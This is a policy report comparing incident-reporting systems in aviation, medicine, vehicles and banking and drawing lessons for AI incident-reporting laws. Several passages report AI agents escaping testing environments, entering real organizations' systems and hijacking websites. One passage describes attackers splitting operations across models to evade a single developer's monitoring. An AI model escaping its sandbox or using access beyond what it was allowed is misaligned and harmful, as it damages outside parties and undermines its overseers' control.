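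Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven points: the goal (learning or accountability), who sends and receives the reports, whether the reports concern safety, security or rights, how far a danger must develop before anyone reports it, whether the law requires reporting, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with the report. The table covers several of these points for five systems.

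| System | Who reports | Compulsory? | Recipient | Covers events without harm? | Can the public see the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, US | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | No | NASA | Yes | Selected reports, without names |
| Medicines, worldwide | Drug companies, doctors, patients | For companies | National regulators, which forward reports to a World Health Organization database | Mostly no | Summary figures |
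| Medical devices, US | Manufacturers, hospitals, doctors, patients | For manufacturers and hospitals | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Some malfunctions | Yes, without patients' names |
| Automated vehicles, US | Companies named in a federal order | Yes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | No | Yes, except details that companies claim as confidential |
| Suspicious transactions, US | Banks and other financial firms | Yes | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury | Yes, suspicion is enough | No |

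### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the newsletter of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

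The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. It turned to NASA to run a new system because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents, and ASRS opened in April 1976. The FAA still helps pay for it and offers an incentive to report. Under the terms in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

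- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

People who hold up ASRS as a model for AI can easily overlook the second condition, which excludes accidents from immunity. The AI laws mostly cover events in which somebody has already died or been hurt, so a developer that wanted immunity for reporting a death would be asking for more protection than ASRS gives pilots.

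Two ASRS analysts, from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and may telephone the reporter to clarify details. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter, return the strip of the form bearing the person's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. ASRS is therefore confidential rather than anonymous, which is important because, as Wei and Heim point out, anonymous reports can make follow-up difficult or impossible.

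By April 2026, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts to organizations able to fix a problem. It now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month. ASRS cannot order changes, but some alerts have led to them. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year led an FAA office to promise to correct charts that showed conflicting directions for a holding pattern. NASA says the reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

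ASRS data has therefore been useful for changing designs and rules. It is not reliable for measuring how often incidents happen, because the number of reports depends on how many people choose to write and NASA does not verify what they write, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. NASA calls the number of crashes ASRS has prevented unknowable.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how complete an aviation database is. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had already filed.

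The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and establish its probable cause. It has no regulatory power, which Wei and Heim think makes companies more willing to take part in its investigations.

One of those investigations found a serious failure to use reports. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that one controller had been handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, although enough staff were present to split the work. The board concluded that this had increased the controller's workload and reduced their awareness of the traffic.

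Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that in the years before the collision, reporting systems received an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The reports described trouble with combined controller positions and helicopters flying above their recommended altitudes. Aircraft position data also showed about 390 encounters a month in which an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other. FlightGlobal reported a total of 15,214 such encounters between October 2021 and December 2024.

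The failure had several causes. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, so estimates of how many occurred conflicted. Few of the organizations concerned knew what data existed. The FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether somebody had broken a rule, and managers often discouraged reports because reports made the facility look bad, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The Army's own safety system contained no records of mishaps or near misses from the area.

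Aviation's reporting systems had collected the warning, but nobody combined the reports and acted on the pattern. AI reporting has the same weakness because no authority in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied is responsible for combining developers' reports.

### Medicines

Medicines are the clearest example of harmonized reporting across borders. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990. Its 1994 guideline, E2A, gave them a shared definition of a "serious" reaction to a medicine. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or causes a birth defect. Doctors can also use their judgement to classify other medically important events as serious. The European Commission's draft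 guidance on AI incidents uses a similar test for harm to health.

E2A also sets common deadlines for reporting reactions in clinical trials. If an unexpected reaction kills a patient or threatens their life, the company has 7 calendar days to tell the regulator and 8 more to send a fuller report. The company has 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions. For medicines already on sale, the usual limit for serious cases is also 15 days.

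The rule for when the reporting period starts is unusually clear. It starts once a company has four facts: an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine, an identifiable source for the report and a suspected reaction. The company cannot delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. Under a similar rule for AI, the period in the fictional hospital case would start on Friday, when the developer learned of the death and so had an identifiable victim. The state laws also start it then, but this rule would leave less room for legal dispute.

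ICH also agreed on an electronic format for case reports, called E2B, and a medical vocabulary called MedDRA. MedDRA groups reports of a "heart attack" and a "myocardial infarction" under the same term, so software can count them together. National regulators forward their reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization database run by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The programme behind it began with ten countries in 1968, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects around the world. VigiBase now holds more than 40 million reports.

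Combining reports proved useful in spring 2021, when doctors in several countries reported unusual blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, from the EU's database, which uses the ICH format and vocabulary. On 7 April the agency concluded that the vaccine's product information should list the clots as a very rare side effect.

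Those 86 cases were among about 25 million people in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom who had received the vaccine, a rate of 3.4 per million. A country that had vaccinated a million people would have expected only three or four cases and could easily have missed the pattern. Thirteen days later, the database held 222 cases among about 34 million people, or 6.5 per million. The rate had nearly doubled, probably in part because the publicity led doctors to look for such clots and report them. Reporting rates therefore depend partly on how much attention a problem is getting, even when the count of people exposed is good.

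Reports usually capture only a small part of the harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported reactions with an independent estimate of the real number. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Spontaneous reports are therefore useful for finding new and unusual reactions, like the clots, but they are a poor measure of how common a reaction is.

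Harmonization did little to solve this problem, because most of the missing reports would have to come from doctors and patients, who see the harm first and in many countries have no duty to report it. The AI laws also depend on the developer, although the harm appears in hospitals and homes. Harmonization has also been slow. ICH adopted the current version of its electronic format in 2012, and the EU did not make it mandatory until 2022.

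### Medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctions in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, which the public can search in the MAUDE database. Wei and Heim cite an analysis estimating that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central system come from device manufacturers under the mandatory rules.

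MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device reports, helped to change the rules on surgical staplers. In 2019 the FDA warned surgeons that it had received over 41,000 reports about surgical staplers and staples for internal use between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. In 2021 it moved the staplers to a higher risk class with stricter requirements. The warning might have come sooner if more of the reports had been public. Kaiser Health News found in 2019 that manufacturers had filed many malfunction reports under an FDA exemption that kept them out of MAUDE. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a non-public database. The FDA ended the exemption programme in 2019 and released the old reports.

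MAUDE has been much less useful for AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI or machine learning. It found that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), while another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The share of reports in which AI may have contributed could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, depending on how the unclear reports are treated.

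*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied reports on AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market from 2010 to 2023. It concluded that the current reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective, partly because the system developed around physical devices that break. Software that overlooks a tumour in a scan keeps running normally, so there is no obvious malfunction to report, and the doctor may never learn of the mistake. Few reports about an AI device could therefore mean either that it works well or that nobody notices its errors.

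### Automated vehicles

The closest existing system to AI incident reporting is NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which covers crashes involving two kinds of driving technology. An automated driving system, like the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving within set conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. NHTSA issued the order in 2021, and the current version took effect in June 2025.

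| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Lesser crash with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking | Report by the 15th of the following month | No report |

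The system must have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The five days start when the company receives "notice", which can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. They start even if the company has not verified the facts, because NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). If an AI law used the same trigger, a newspaper article alleging that the developer's model had hurt patients could start the clock in the hospital case.

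The 2025 version is less demanding than earlier ones. It dropped a one-day deadline for some crashes and no longer requires companies to file monthly reports when they have nothing to report. It also stopped covering Level 2 crashes in which the vehicle had to be towed but none of the more serious conditions applied, a change that Consumer Reports criticized as a loss of safety data. NHTSA now expects some 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports and updates a year. It estimates that these will take two hours each and 19,208 hours in total, down from 31,319.

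NHTSA's old order could require several companies to report the same crash. Now one report is generally enough unless another company has different information. NHTSA also gives each incident an identifier so that the public can match reports, although this can fail when a report has missing or wrong details. This system is simpler than DORA, under which every affected bank reports the same outage.

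Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the crash description. Those fields are among the most useful to other developers. Electrek, an electric-car news site, found that Tesla had redacted the description in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. When Tesla's robotaxi reports later became readable, the descriptions suggested that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Without the descriptions, researchers could have wrongly counted those crashes as failures of the automated system.

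The order does not ask for mileage or fleet size, so the data cannot show whose cars are safer. A company with 1,000 cars will usually have more crashes than one with ten. Companies whose vehicles send back detailed data also learn of more crashes than companies that rely on customer reports, so better monitoring can make a company look more dangerous. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the reports are valuable for monitoring incidents but cannot support safety comparisons without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven.

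Outsiders can calculate a crash rate for a company's automated vehicles only if the company publishes its mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance for automated vehicles, combined the robotaxi company Waymo's crash reports with its published mileage. It estimated 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles in four cities, depending on how many miles the cars had driven during the period.

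In 2026, NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage because it sees the order as an early warning of defects, not a scorecard. It also declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies. Both decisions are defensible for an agency that can demand more information whenever a report worries it, but they make the data less useful to everyone else.

### What the crash reports led to

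The order passes the early-warning test most clearly, because NHTSA's investigators use the reports to choose cases. According to Fortune (2024), investigations into Zoox, Tesla, Ford and other companies that spring relied heavily on data from the order.

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) cites crash reports under the order as the reason and counts 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. Investigators had watched video of each crash and seen cars change lanes into other vehicles and fail to stop for obstacles. In June they asked Avride about these and similar incidents. Avride reviewed the crashes together with its own records of near misses, and on 19 August it filed a recall covering the software in 223 vehicles.

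The result is less impressive than that sequence suggests. According to Avride's own chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company released the main fixes between January and March and had installed them on every car by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. The investigation may have contributed to a later update that warns the person supervising the car of a possible collision. The reports did give the public an account of the defect, and they made Avride examine the crashes as a group, which it might not have done otherwise.

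Companies do not always report fully or on time. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Two of Cruise's reports left out the dragging, which NHTSA discovered when it watched video it had requested from the company. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million, and it amended four other reports. It also had to start telling NHTSA how many vehicles it operated and how far they drove, which the reporting order doesn't require. NHTSA later opened an investigation into Tesla, which had filed numerous reports several months after the crashes instead of within five days, according to AP's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes*. Tesla blamed a problem with data collection.

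Some dangerous incidents involve no crash. In 2025 a Waymo car passed a school bus that had stopped for children and extended its stop sign. The order did not require a report because the car hit nothing. NHTSA still opened an investigation and thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The incident led to a much larger recall than Avride's. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB.

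### Suspicious transactions

Banks must report customers they suspect of crimes such as money laundering. This makes suspicious transaction reporting the nearest equivalent to a duty to report the misuse of AI. In the United States, a bank must generally report within 30 days of detecting suspicious activity of $5,000 or more, and it must not tell the customer. The law shields the bank from civil lawsuits over the report, but the bank can face very large fines if it fails to report.

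Banks report a great deal because reporting carries little risk and staying silent carries a lot. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of the reports they received, a share that had not changed since 2006. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Those banks had filed about 640,000 reports in 2017, and at the median bank only 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

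Both figures understate the value of the reports. Police can search old reports when they begin a new case, and the bank that filed a report may never learn that it was used. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and over 72% of those staff had used reports from financial firms in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The system is therefore useful overall, even though most individual reports achieve little. It is harder to tell whether the system catches crimes early, because the outcomes of investigations are mostly secret.

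Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how fines can make banks' reports less informative. A bank knows more about its customers than the police do, so its choice of whom to report is valuable information. If the fine for missing a criminal is high enough, the bank is safest reporting every doubtful customer, and the police no longer learn anything from its choice. Takáts proposes lower fines and a small fee for each report.

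This is a risk for a law on AI misuse. In version A of the hospital case, the developer's monitoring flags the criminals' account on Wednesday. A rule copied from banking would require the developer to report its suspicion then, before it knows about the hospitals and much earlier than any of the AI laws would. But the developer may flag thousands of accounts, most of them belonging to students, security professionals and people testing the limits. If it faced a heavy fine for every criminal it failed to report, it would probably report them all. The report on the hospital attackers would then reach the authority on time but wait in a queue with the others.

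### Which features go with useful data

Wei and Heim's comparison is a good source of design ideas but weak evidence of what causes success, because it covers nine industries chosen for their robust reporting systems. A feature that all nine share might also be common in systems that failed. Aviation has become safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, and nobody can isolate the effect of ASRS.

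The Federal Railroad Administration modelled a close-call reporting system on aviation's ASRS and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Independence and confidentiality were therefore not enough to secure wide participation. The FAA had also given immunity to people who reported to ASRS, and the aviation industry was involved early in its design. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would readily join such a scheme, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. Most of their staff also lack the unions that help to run some of the FAA's other programmes.

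**Independent analysis.** ASRS reports go to experts who work for neither the airlines nor the regulator. After the Washington collision, the independent NTSB assembled the evidence the FAA had failed to use. Dixon and Frase want a similar board to investigate significant AI incidents. But such a board usually begins work after an accident, so somebody else would have to look for patterns beforehand.

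**Feedback to reporters.** People who write to ASRS can read about similar cases in a newsletter with more than 1.5 million reads a year. Banks hear little about what happens to their reports, and the railway companies that left their scheme complained that it had achieved too little. Feedback may lead to better reports, but a system that receives good reports also has more to tell the people who sent them.

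**A denominator** is the number of doses, miles or users against which to compare the number of incidents. Nobody can calculate an incident rate without one. The European Medicines Agency knew roughly how many people had received the vaccine, while NHTSA does not collect mileage from most companies. AI developers know how many people use each version of a model and could report the figure every quarter, confidentially if necessary. Without it, an authority that received twice as many reports about one model as about another could not tell whether the first was more dangerous or just more widely used.

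NHTSA caught Cruise's omissions only because it could demand the video. ASRS has no such powers and still gets useful reports, probably because pilots who volunteer reports have little reason to mislead NASA. A company reporting its own failure to a regulator does have a reason to mislead it, so follow-up powers seem more important for the AI laws than for a voluntary scheme.

The strongest evidence of cause and effect concerns how clearly a rule defines what companies must report. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies did not report cases in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Comparing states that changed their laws with states that didn't gives better evidence than comparing whole industries,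 although states that closed the loophole may also have been improving enforcement in other ways.

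## What AI incident data exist so far and what they show

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from four public collections, which all depend on someone making an incident public first. Developers also publish some accounts of misuse, and an older US law produces many reports about child abuse material. The new AI laws have added almost no public data, and California does not have to publish any figures until 1 January 2027. The test of incident data, as in aviation and medicine, is whether they led to changes, allowed fair comparisons or gave early warning.

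### Four public collections

| Collection | How cases arrive | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit news stories and other accounts, and editors group those about the same event | An "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | The monitor collects reports from reputable news media | The OECD's definition of an AI incident, with hazards as a separate category |
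| AIAAIC Repository | Members of the public submit cases | A sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | It takes cases from the AI Incident Database and sorts them by cause and type of risk | The same as the AI Incident Database |

Some of the differences between the collections come from their definitions, which Sidhu and colleagues compare. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) by definition excludes anything a company keeps secret. The AI Incident Database accepts allegations, so some of its cases may have had little to do with AI. It also ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, so a few energetic volunteers can raise the total. The MIT tracker labels existing cases without adding new ones, so its agreement with the AI Incident Database is not independent confirmation.

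On 13 October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Schwab and colleagues, citing Stanford University's AI Index, report that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. They add that the OECD's monitor shows an even sharper rise since January 2025. They see both as signs that incidents are increasing, but warn that neither source is complete.

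### Why the count can rise without more danger

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities: how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and what share of that harm people notice and report. A 55% rise in one year could therefore occur without AI becoming more dangerous to use. If use grew by 30%, the share of incidents that reached the press grew by 20%, and the rate of harm per use stayed the same, the count would rise by 56%, almost exactly the increase in the database. If use doubled and the share reported stayed the same, a 56% rise would mean that the rate of harm per use had fallen by 22%.

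Nobody knows which of these happened, because there are no good figures for AI use or for the share of incidents reported. Press attention does vary between kinds of incident. In the public-health study, the 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles generated 565 reports, or about 7.5 each, while the 296 deepfake incidents generated about 3.8 each. Incidents of a kind that attracts fewer reports are probably also more likely to attract none, and those never enter the database.

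Press coverage and incident databases also influence each other. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline that described deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study. Such articles lead reporters to look for more cases, and volunteers then submit the articles to the database.

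Slow reporting distorts incident counts for the most recent months. For autonomous vehicles, reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. An annual count taken soon after the year ends will therefore be too low, and a fall in the latest months may only mean that some reports have not arrived yet.

### Checking the news against official crash reports

California's collision records allow a rare comparison between an official count and one based on news stories. Every company that tests autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and its mileage every year. The public-health study compared these collision reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 onwards.

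The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall in step and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Shifting the news series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.199. The researchers then used each source to sort the months into six phases borrowed from epidemiology, which run from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to a problem that is rare and under control. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

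Part of the mismatch is unsurprising because the official records include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. They reach 22 a month, while the database never has more than four. A news count could still follow deaths and serious injuries fairly well, but comparing it with all collisions can't show whether it does. The study reports results for 85 months, but the period it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, contains only 74.

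The researchers used the mileage records to calculate the number of incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, this rate fell while the number of vehicle incidents in the database stayed flat. They concluded that growth in driving, rather than greater danger, accounted for the incidents. The fall was not statistically significant, because a trend at least that strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed. The method is sound, but four years of sparse data are too little to support the conclusion.

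Because the statistics alone performed badly, the researchers propose that panels of experts decide which phase a problem is in, much as health officials do during an epidemic. To show that this could work, they read the news reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Those choices are sensible, but the researchers had already seen the official data. A fairer test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen that data and compare their answers with it.

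### Deepfakes, where no official count exists

No authority counts deepfakes, so in place of mileage the same study used the number of "stars", or bookmarks, that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. It gave older stars less weight and adjusted for press attention using Google search data. On this measure, deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there until the data ended 43 months later. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

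The March 2022 shift held up when the researchers varied their assumptions, but its cause is doubtful. They link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both first appeared in 2023. In March 2022, a fake video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender also made news around the world. GitHub bookmarks are a weak measure of use, because many people make deepfakes with commercial apps that never appear on the site.

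The study's test of government and company policies is open to a similar objection. It found that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, while later measures such as the EU AI Act had no effect or coincided with more risk. But hardly any deepfake incidents were recorded in 2020, so the fall could rest on a handful of cases. The study's broader explanation is more convincing, since regulators can contact the few companies that run robotaxis but cannot recall software that thousands of anonymous people have already copied.

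The databases are therefore poorly suited to comparisons, and they gave no early warning of the deepfake shift, because researchers found it years later. The databases are useful mainly as collections of examples that show legislators and companies what kinds of harm have already occurred.

### What developers publish about misuse

Developers can see misuse that never reaches the press. In February 2024 OpenAI began publishing accounts of malicious users it had banned, and by October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. That case resembles version A of the fictional hospital attack, which the developer would not have to report to California.

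The best-known account concerns espionage by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators on 10 August 2026 that the group had targeted about 30 organizations and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic shut the operation down, warned the victims, worked with authorities and then published the case so that others could defend themselves, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic's response passes the test on warnings, though the company had no legal duty to act as it did.

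Guru also described a change in technique that limits what any one company can report. Attackers now divide an operation into small steps, give the simpler ones to less capable models whose weights anyone can download, and then return to a frontier model to finish. Each developer sees only part of the attack, and nobody monitors the downloaded models.

These accounts cannot show how common misuse is. Companies choose which cases to publish, and a company with more investigators will find more cases. Not every developer publishes such accounts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Meta issued quarterly reports on threats to its social media platforms, such as influence operations, but none on its frontier models. The lack of reports does not mean that nobody misused those models.

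After OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. It stopped testing and told those organizations. OpenAI had described its failure in enough detail for another company to look for the same thing, which is the kind of learning that near-miss reporting should produce. Voluntary disclosure still leaves gaps. According to Mission Local, Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not made public, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

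### A million reports about child abuse material

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that passes them to the police. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the "vast majority" of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material it had gathered to train AI models. These reports concerned images Amazon had found in its training data, so the increase is not evidence that people used AI to make a million new ones. Amazon said it had deliberately set a wide scanning threshold, which produced false positives.

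The complaint that the reports lacked usable detail is also correct about Amazon's reports, but not about every company's. Amazon did not say where the material came from, and the head of NCMEC's reporting line told Bloomberg that this made its reports "inactionable". Other companies' AI-related reports did contain information that NCMEC could pass to the police. Reports can differ in this way because the law requires companies to report but lets them decide most of what the reports contain.

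NCMEC's data therefore help individual investigations but are a poor guide to trends, since one company's decision to scan its files multiplied the total by about fifteen. Data reported under the new AI laws could have the same problem on a smaller scale. With only a few developers reporting, a change in one company's monitoring could look like a change in the danger from AI.

### What the mandatory rules have produced

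At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number but said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the summer's incidents. He had already told the committee that the state knew of these incidents through voluntary disclosure. The portal may have received no reports, or Snow may have felt bound to keep them secret.

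The office had by then briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and was still writing its procedures for handling a report. Bauer-Kahan thought that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under the law. That seems right for 2026. None of the incidents that companies had described by the August hearing had triggered a mandatory report to the state. The voluntary accounts helped prompt the governor's proposals for a stricter law, so they meet, or at least come close to meeting, the test of changing a rule. Announcing the proposals in November, the governor referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

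The first official figures are due by 1 January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature a report on critical safety incidents. The office must then report every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first report will cover incidents the office has reviewed, so one that a developer reports in late December 2026 may not appear until 2028. CalMatters (2025) explained that the state may redact even the copies of developers' reports that it sends to legislators and the governor. From 2027, the Attorney General must also publish anonymized totals of employees' reports about their companies.

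A total of zero is quite possible, and nobody could tell from it whether companies had nothing to report, had failed to trace a harm to their models or had ignored the law. The state could make the figure more informative by also publishing how many developers the law covers and how many below-threshold incidents they reported.

The EU has set no comparable date, and Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish how many reports it receives. The public learns about reporting from officials' answers to journalists, such as the confirmation that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. These answers give little indication of the total number of reports.

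The fictional attack of March 2027 would leave very different traces in these sources, depending on how the criminals got the model.

| Source | Version A: customers | Version B: stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | Only if the press learns that a model was involved | Only if the press learns that a model was involved |
| Developer's threat report | Likely, if the company chooses to publish the case | Less likely, since there is no customer account to ban |
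| California's summary, due 1 January 2028 | Absent | One anonymous incident |
| New York's first summary, due in 2028 | Absent | One anonymous incident |
| European AI Office | Probably reported, with no date for publication | Reported, with no date for publication |

A researcher in 2028 who relied on official American figures would therefore find no trace of version A. In version B, the same researcher might count the attack twice, because they couldn't tell from two anonymous totals that both included the same event.

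### What it would take to calculate a rate

Calculating a rate of incidents per use requires a consistent count, a measure of use, and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. A developer can sometimes supply the first two by itself. Anthropic counted three break-ins in 141,000 test logs, or about one in 47,000. This is one of the few AI incident figures with a denominator, but probably the wrong one, because the break-ins happened only in tests that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake. If only ten tests had such a connection, the useful figure would be three in ten.

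The right measure of use therefore depends on the harm. The number of conversations is a reasonable measure for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but hours worked or actions taken would be better for an agent, since an agent that runs all day has more chances to go wrong than one that answers a single question. Developers would have to report these figures for each version of a model, because a company-wide total would not show whether a new version was worse than the last. Use is harder to measure for models that anyone can download, as the deepfake study found, because their developers cannot see how much people use them.

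Unreported incidents are the hardest to count, but researchers can estimate their number by comparing two independent lists. Suppose that in one year developers report 40 attacks on hospitals involving an AI model, hospitals report 50, and 20 attacks appear on both lists. The developers reported 20 of the hospitals' 50, or 40%. If the lists are independent, the developers' 40 reports are also about 40% of all such attacks, so the total is about 100.

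The four public collections cannot serve as the two lists, because they all draw on public accounts, mostly from the press. Their cases would overlap heavily, so the method would greatly overestimate how complete they are. Reports from developers and hospitals would work much better, since developers and hospitals see different parts of the attack. Officials would need to know when two reports describe the same event, and hospitals would need to record whether they had found any sign of AI, which the rules for ordinary cyberattacks may not require.

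## Ways to align reporting across countries, and the case against

Governments could align their AI reporting rules loosely, by agreeing on a few terms, or tightly, by letting one authority collect reports for everybody. The argument for doing either rests on three claims:

1. Serious AI incidents cross borders, so no country can see the whole of one by itself.
2. Separate rules take time from the people who are dealing with an incident, and they scatter the evidence among several authorities.
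3. Authorities can share important parts of a reporting regime without changing the jobs their legislatures gave them.

### Whether serious AI incidents cross borders

Incidents involving frontier models often cross borders. Schwab and colleagues explain that training determines a model's capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on one company's choices about training data and safety tuning, but people can make the images wherever the model is available. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the company told Australia's government that an agent had broken into one of the government's sites. Neither country hosts a frontier developer.

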